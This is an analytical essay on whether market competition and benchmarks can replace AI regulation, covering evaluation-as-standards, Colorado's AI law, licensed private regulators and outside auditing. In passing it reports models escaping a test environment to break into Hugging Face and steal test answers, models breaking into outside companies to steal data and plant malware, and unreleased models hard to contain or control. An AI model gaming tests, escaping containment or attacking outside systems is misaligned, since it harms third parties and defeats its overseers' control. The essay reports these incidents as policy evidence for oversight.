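The chain might tell her that its software had passed a fairness evaluation, much as a manufacturer would say that a kettle meets a safety standard. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, argue that this resemblance gives evaluations an authority they haven't earned. They use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognized professional body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has strict voting procedures, rules for balancing participants' interests and policies for dealing with opposing views.

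In other industries, the standard normally comes first, and the evaluation checks whether a product meets it. For example, a committee agrees on the impact a child's car seat must withstand, and then a laboratory crash-tests the seat. AI developers write evaluations without any such agreement, and because new ones appear constantly, a company can choose the ones that suit it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that people who accept an evaluation as a standard will also accept its writer as a standard-setter. A company that has written a test for bias is then treated as an authority on bias. Decisions shift from regulators and from specialists in civil rights, privacy or consumer protection to AI engineers.

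The evidence consists of what companies and governments have written and said. OpenAI's safety page describes the company as "leading the way in safety" and covers child protection, bias and elections. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, offers a safety leaderboard with tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness". The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI evaluations, calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". Governments use similar language. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with evaluations as a central task.

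This shows how people talk, but it is weaker evidence that authority has moved, because Abdu and Jacobs give no case of an agency dropping a planned rule on the strength of a company's evaluation. One of their main examples is also ambiguous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI is in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation, but Amodei said his purpose was to make sure that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", so he may well have expected there to be one.

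Abdu and Jacobs don't treat ordinary standards as a model of democracy either. Since about the 1980s, small groups of companies have often set standards faster by leaving out other interested parties, and large corporations have backed complicated standards to keep out competitors. They therefore doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough. They want people, including representatives of the public interest, to deliberate and agree on the standard before anyone writes the test. In the supermarket case, employers, employment lawyers and job seekers would first have to agree on how software may treat a gap in someone's career, and the 500 pairs would come afterwards. That would take time, and speed was the market's clearest advantage over legislation.

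### Benchmarking as a civic association

People who neither sell nor regulate AI can also write tests. In *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, a July 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Jensen and Reynolds make the best case that testing can be democratic. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, worried that citizens who are free to pursue their own affairs become isolated, and so achieve little and are easy to dominate. His remedy was for people to form associations to deal with shared problems. Jensen and Reynolds see a similar danger in people passively accepting the decisions of AI systems. They want universities, think tanks and local groups to write tests in the fields they know, publish the results and press companies and agencies to respond.

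Jensen and Reynolds's group at CSIS has built such a test, which measures what models recommend in foreign policy crises. DeepSeek V2, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct favoured the use of force more than the other models did, especially when advising democracies such as the United States and Britain. Krier and Wang had said that companies would have little reason to measure escalation in a crisis, so the test is an example of outsiders filling a gap the market leaves. Jensen and Reynolds also want people other than users to take part in evaluations, such as members of the affected community when an AI system helps to decide who gets social benefits. By the same principle, job applicants would help to evaluate systems used in hiring.

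They are closer to Hoffman and Beato on law, since they want American policy to rely more on benchmarking, with civil society involved, than on regulation. But they also argue, as *Superagency* does not, that benchmarking must be free of both government and industry interests, or narrow interests will take it over. They therefore want the most important funding to come from philanthropic foundations.

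The condition of independence is hard to meet even within their own plan, in which companies would supply computing power and technical advice, agencies would supply data, and legislators would provide some of the money. In a later CSIS article, *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, Reynolds suggests that the State Department could use benchmarking to advance American strategic interests. Benchmarking used this way would not be independent of government, though it may be good foreign policy.

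According to Contrary Research, two doctoral students at Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 as a side project, the kind of voluntary effort Tocqueville might have recognized. It is now a company, and AInauten's *The leaderboard you can't game, funded by the companies it ranks* reports that AI developers on the leaderboard also help to fund it. On that account it is not independent of industry, even leaving aside the private testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it is not independent of government. University benchmarks come closer to meeting both conditions, although Aspen Digital notes in a guide to benchmarks that academics have incentives of their own. Even when a benchmark's author is independent, the developer still chooses which scores to put in its announcement.

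The closest thing to the civic model is probably the work described in *Democracy and AI*, a review of the year by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in AI systems. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and over 70 per cent agreed across political groups on what counts as bias. The deliberation came before the test, as Abdu and Jacobs recommend. In Sri Lanka, CIP worked with local civil society organizations to test how chatbots handle practical civic questions around an election. If a test like that finds a chatbot misleading voters, the developer still decides whether to correct it, and may have little commercial reason to do so in a market as small as Sri Lanka.

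## Whether competition can enforce safety without law

Distorted rankings weaken the argument in *Superagency*, as does the fact that only users get a vote, but the argument could survive both problems if competition still made developers fix dangerous products. A regulator sets a standard, checks whether companies meet it, and forces them to correct the problem when they don't. An aviation authority, for example, specifies the load a wing must bear, reviews the test results, and grounds an aircraft that fails.

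Competition partly performs each function of a safety law. A leaderboard gives developers a target, but no one has judged that level safe. Rivals check one another's claims, as Cohere did with Chatbot Arena. Customers compel correction by leaving, as the hospital group did when it chose another chatbot over Halden's.

Whether competition can enforce safety depends on what buyers can find out. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to license a startup's AI platform under a contract that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, yet the clause was removed only after last-minute negotiations. A hospital that signed such a contract would have to rely on the vendor's own figures, and it wouldn't switch vendors over a fault it couldn't detect.

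### Colorado's AI law

Colorado provides the best evidence that lawmaking is too slow. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The act required businesses that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement while a legal challenge continued, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Polis signed a lighter replacement on 14 May, so the original act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

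The replacement isn't in force yet either. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, and in October the state was still revising the detailed rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear. No company has had to comply with either version in the more than two and a half years since the first act passed, about twelve times as long as Halden's eleven-week correction.

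But a legislature can also move fast. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the replacement on 1 May, the Senate gave it final approval by 34 votes to 1 on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. The disagreement over what companies should have to do took years, and business prolonged it. Elon Musk's company xAI went to court, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could delay the new law too. Companies' resistance to being regulated therefore causes some of the slowness that Hoffman and Beato complain of.

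The new law would also give the rejected job applicant from the previous section rights that competition did not. The supermarket would have to tell her that software was involved and, within 30 days of rejecting her, explain its role in plain language. She could correct factual errors in her data, which wouldn't help because the gap in her employment is real, but she could also ask a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 he must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The rights are modest and come late, but the market's speed doesn't help her if competition never solves her problem.

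### Robbery laws and medical licences

Kirkus Reviews objects to Hoffman and Beato's comparison with robbery laws because the risks differ, but doesn't say which differences matter. One important difference is that robbery victims know they were robbed and can call the police, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. A robber also has to find each victim separately, while a single fault in a hiring model can affect applicants at many companies at once.

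The comparison supports part of the book's case. The law punishes robbery afterwards and doesn't require a permit to walk down a street. Similarly, a state could let developers release models freely and hold them responsible for any damage. But public authorities would still do all three jobs: a legislature would define the offence, the police would investigate and a court would impose the penalty. The comparison therefore supports laws that punish harm after it occurs, which fits the supplement claim and not the substitute claim.

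According to Kirkus, the book also draws a comparison with the licensing of doctors and lawyers. The comparison fits the book's argument less well, because a licence is the kind of prior permission that permissionless innovation is meant to avoid. States license surgeons because patients can't judge a surgeon's skill in advance and nobody can undo a botched operation. Whether AI models need licences depends on how many of their risks involve harm that users can't judge in advance and nobody can undo.

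### Harm to people who are not customers

Suppose a fault in Halden's chatbot causes $20 million of damage a year and would cost $3 million to repair. If Halden's customers suffer all the damage, they will pay up to $20 million more for a repaired version, and Halden will repair it. If strangers suffer $19 million of the damage, customers will pay at most $1 million more, so Halden would lose at least $2 million by repairing the fault, and a rival that left the same fault alone could charge less.

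Economists call the $19 million an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and a standard cause of market failure. More competition doesn't correct it, and may make it worse by leaving companies less money to spend on protecting those people. Making Halden pay for the damage would correct it. Hoffman's 2023 proposal on liability would do this when a model complies with a dangerous request it should have refused, but courts would have to enforce it.

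A defender of the market could answer that customers care about strangers, or at least about bad publicity. Events in 2026 provided a rough test of this. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, recount how a combination of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models had stolen data from one company and planted malware at another.

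One company's disclosure led its rival to search for similar faults, which counts in favour of competition. But nobody noticed when Anthropic's models broke into other companies, and Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution could have discovered the break-ins or required either company to report them. There is also little sign that customers punished Anthropic. By mid-September, Karpf (2026) described it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock market flotation ahead. Customers may have accepted Anthropic's explanation, or judged that the risk fell on somebody else. Either way, the companies affected by the break-ins could not rely on Anthropic's customers to protect them.

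### Models that stay inside the company

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, but when a developer keeps a model for its own use, there may be no outsider who could notice a problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, found that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only.

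The public cannot vote on an unreleased model in Chatbot Arena, run a benchmark on it or cancel a subscription to it. Iterative deployment cannot correct the model's faults either, because the public never finds them. Yet the developer can still get valuable research out of the model without selling access to it. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

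Withholding a dangerous model may be the responsible choice, since releasing it just so the public could test it would be a poor way to protect people. But a model with access to a company's computers can do damage even if it has no customers, as the break-ins showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing* and want outside auditors to examine internal use as well as products on sale.

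Mills's sources are mostly anonymous. Some of them think the control problems can be fixed, but they also fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Rivalry probably makes that choice more tempting, since a company that pauses an internal model gives up research that its competitors may be doing with theirs. Competition neither sets a safety standard for these models nor checks them, and if anything it discourages companies from fixing the problems. The claim that competition can substitute for law fails most plainly here, because it relies on a public test that internal models never undergo.

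### Standards without compulsion

The failure of market competition doesn't by itself show that a statute would do better. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the strongest case for a private alternative, in which engineers, companies, academics and civil society groups agree on voluntary standards in open meetings, as they did for much of the internet. They argue that such standards are better than traditional regulation at letting competing approaches develop from the bottom up, drawing on people who know the technology, changing quickly and working across borders.

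Mueller and Yoo borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's warning about the "nirvana" fallacy, which is to reject a real arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. This is a better form of Hoffman and Beato's point about robbery. A critic of private standards who accepts it must compare them with statutes as they actually turn out. Mueller and Yoo cite Colorado's 2024 act as one of the statutory alternatives, but the state repealed it before it took effect.

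Mueller and Yoo's standards would also improve on leaderboards, because people other than developers and users could help write them. But Mueller and Yoo admit that the standards would not be binding and that industry could capture the process. They rely mainly on market forces to get companies to adopt the standards, and those forces are weak where the harm falls on strangers. They make a good case that private bodies can set standards, but that is only one of the three jobs.

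### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark try to combine private expertise with legal compulsion. They argue that legislatures can't easily translate their aims into technical requirements, and that the industry bodies that can do so have no democratic mandate to decide questions such as how much discrimination is acceptable in return for efficiency.

Under their scheme, a government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or no unjustified disparity in hiring. Private regulators would then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. A private regulator of banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems, and the regulator could penalize violations. Regulators would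 compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would audit them.

Competition is useful here because it is over how to reach a standard that the public has set. The danger is that companies will pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark expect government audits to prevent this, but they turn to private firms because government is short of technical skill, and audits need some of that same skill. Brundage and colleagues address a similar problem by proposing standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They add that auditors can't yet rule out deliberate deception by the company they are examining. This means a law can require an audit before anyone knows how to do it well.

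Clark works for Anthropic, which would be subject to such a scheme, but he and Hadfield first proposed it in 2019, before the company existed. California has since adopted part of the idea. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), two acts signed on 9 September set criteria for independent AI verification organizations and create a register of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported them, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to separate rules for one state. Freedman and Hadfield want Congress to go further and pass the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Under the bill, licensed organizations would judge whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

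All this supports the claim that competition can supplement law, but it is incompatible with the claim that competition can replace law, because a company that could decline to hire a regulator would go back to testing itself.

### Evaluation under existing law

Ho and colleagues start from existing laws. They point out that if the law school with the restrictive contract had been a federal agency, government policy would have required it to "measure, monitor, and evaluate" the system, and a clause forbidding tests would have conflicted with procurement rules. For uses the government classes as high-impact, agencies must test a system under realistic conditions before deploying it, assess its risks and benefits in writing, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Older statutes on agency performance and evidence-based policy also support this kind of evaluation.

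Duties to evaluate AI already exist and don't depend on predicting a particular harm, which weakens the argument that rules must wait until public use has revealed the real harms. The government is also a large customer. Federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, and a vendor that wants their business has to accept testing. In this case, the law adds to market pressure on vendors by requiring the buyer to check the product.

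Federal procurement rules don't bind private buyers such as supermarkets, and they don't cover models that developers keep in-house. Ho and colleagues hope that private buyers will learn from the public rules, but buyers don't have to. They also name money and independence as unsolved problems. Independence is a problem because an agency that has championed a system may not want to find out that it doesn't work.

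### A self-regulatory organization

*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent body, with industry input, to vet the safety of AI models. It would be patterned on FINRA, a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. An AI version could update its tests as quickly as developers update their models, and its supervising agency could stop the release of a model that failed.

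In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute in August, Frazier (2026) warns that the arrangement would not stay private for long. When Congress set up securities self-regulation in the 1930s, the head of the SEC said that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 because of gaps in the industry's performance, and the agency has been closely involved ever since.

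Frazier sees a constitutional dilemma in this. Congress can't give a private body coercive power without public supervision, and a body that can keep a model off the market has a lot of it. But close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Frazier would instead have several specialized bodies, each under an agency that knows its field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. These bodies would write the standards and do the testing, but only the government could punish a company or block a model.

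Frazier also concedes that some of the federal takeover was justified, because the exchanges had not policed themselves well enough. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, takes that as the main lesson of financial regulation and would allow self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role. Frazier and Steele disagree about how much government involvement is desirable, but neither believes that an industry body can compel compliance alone.

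### Voluntary access and the charge of regulatory capture

Some developers already let outsiders test models before release. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has this access at OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes its findings. The public rarely sees the terms of such arrangements. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually set the terms in individual contracts and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

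Even with those limits, this is industry self-governance at its best, because an outside evaluator can find a fault before any customer encounters it. But testing before release doesn't cover models a company never intends to release. The company also chooses its evaluators and can presumably decline to renew the arrangement, and a developer with something to hide can refuse outside testing altogether. Hatheway notes that METR also receives computing credits from laboratories it works with. The government's testing centre, CAISI, depends on voluntary agreements too. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and none of these evaluators can order a company to stop.

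Amodei has come to doubt that voluntary measures are enough. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), says that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top", but that commercial incentives could also produce a race to the bottom. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists employee-like access for evaluators among the proposed principles, so developers could no longer turn evaluators away.

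David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). The charge is plausible, because compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $10 million outside audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% at one with $50 million. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by scaling its requirements to developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Karpf, who agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, also objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone.

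Sacks's position comes close to the claim that competition can substitute for law. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he leaves safety to the developers and calls the fears about AI "a panic". If he is right about the size of the danger, less enforcement is needed. But the charge of regulatory capture is an objection to who would write the rules and who would gain from them. It gives no reason to think that customers can enforce the safety of a model they have never heard of.

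The charge also fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Compulsory testing could protect Anthropic if it kept newcomers out, but the waiting period of 60 to 90 days would probably hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up.
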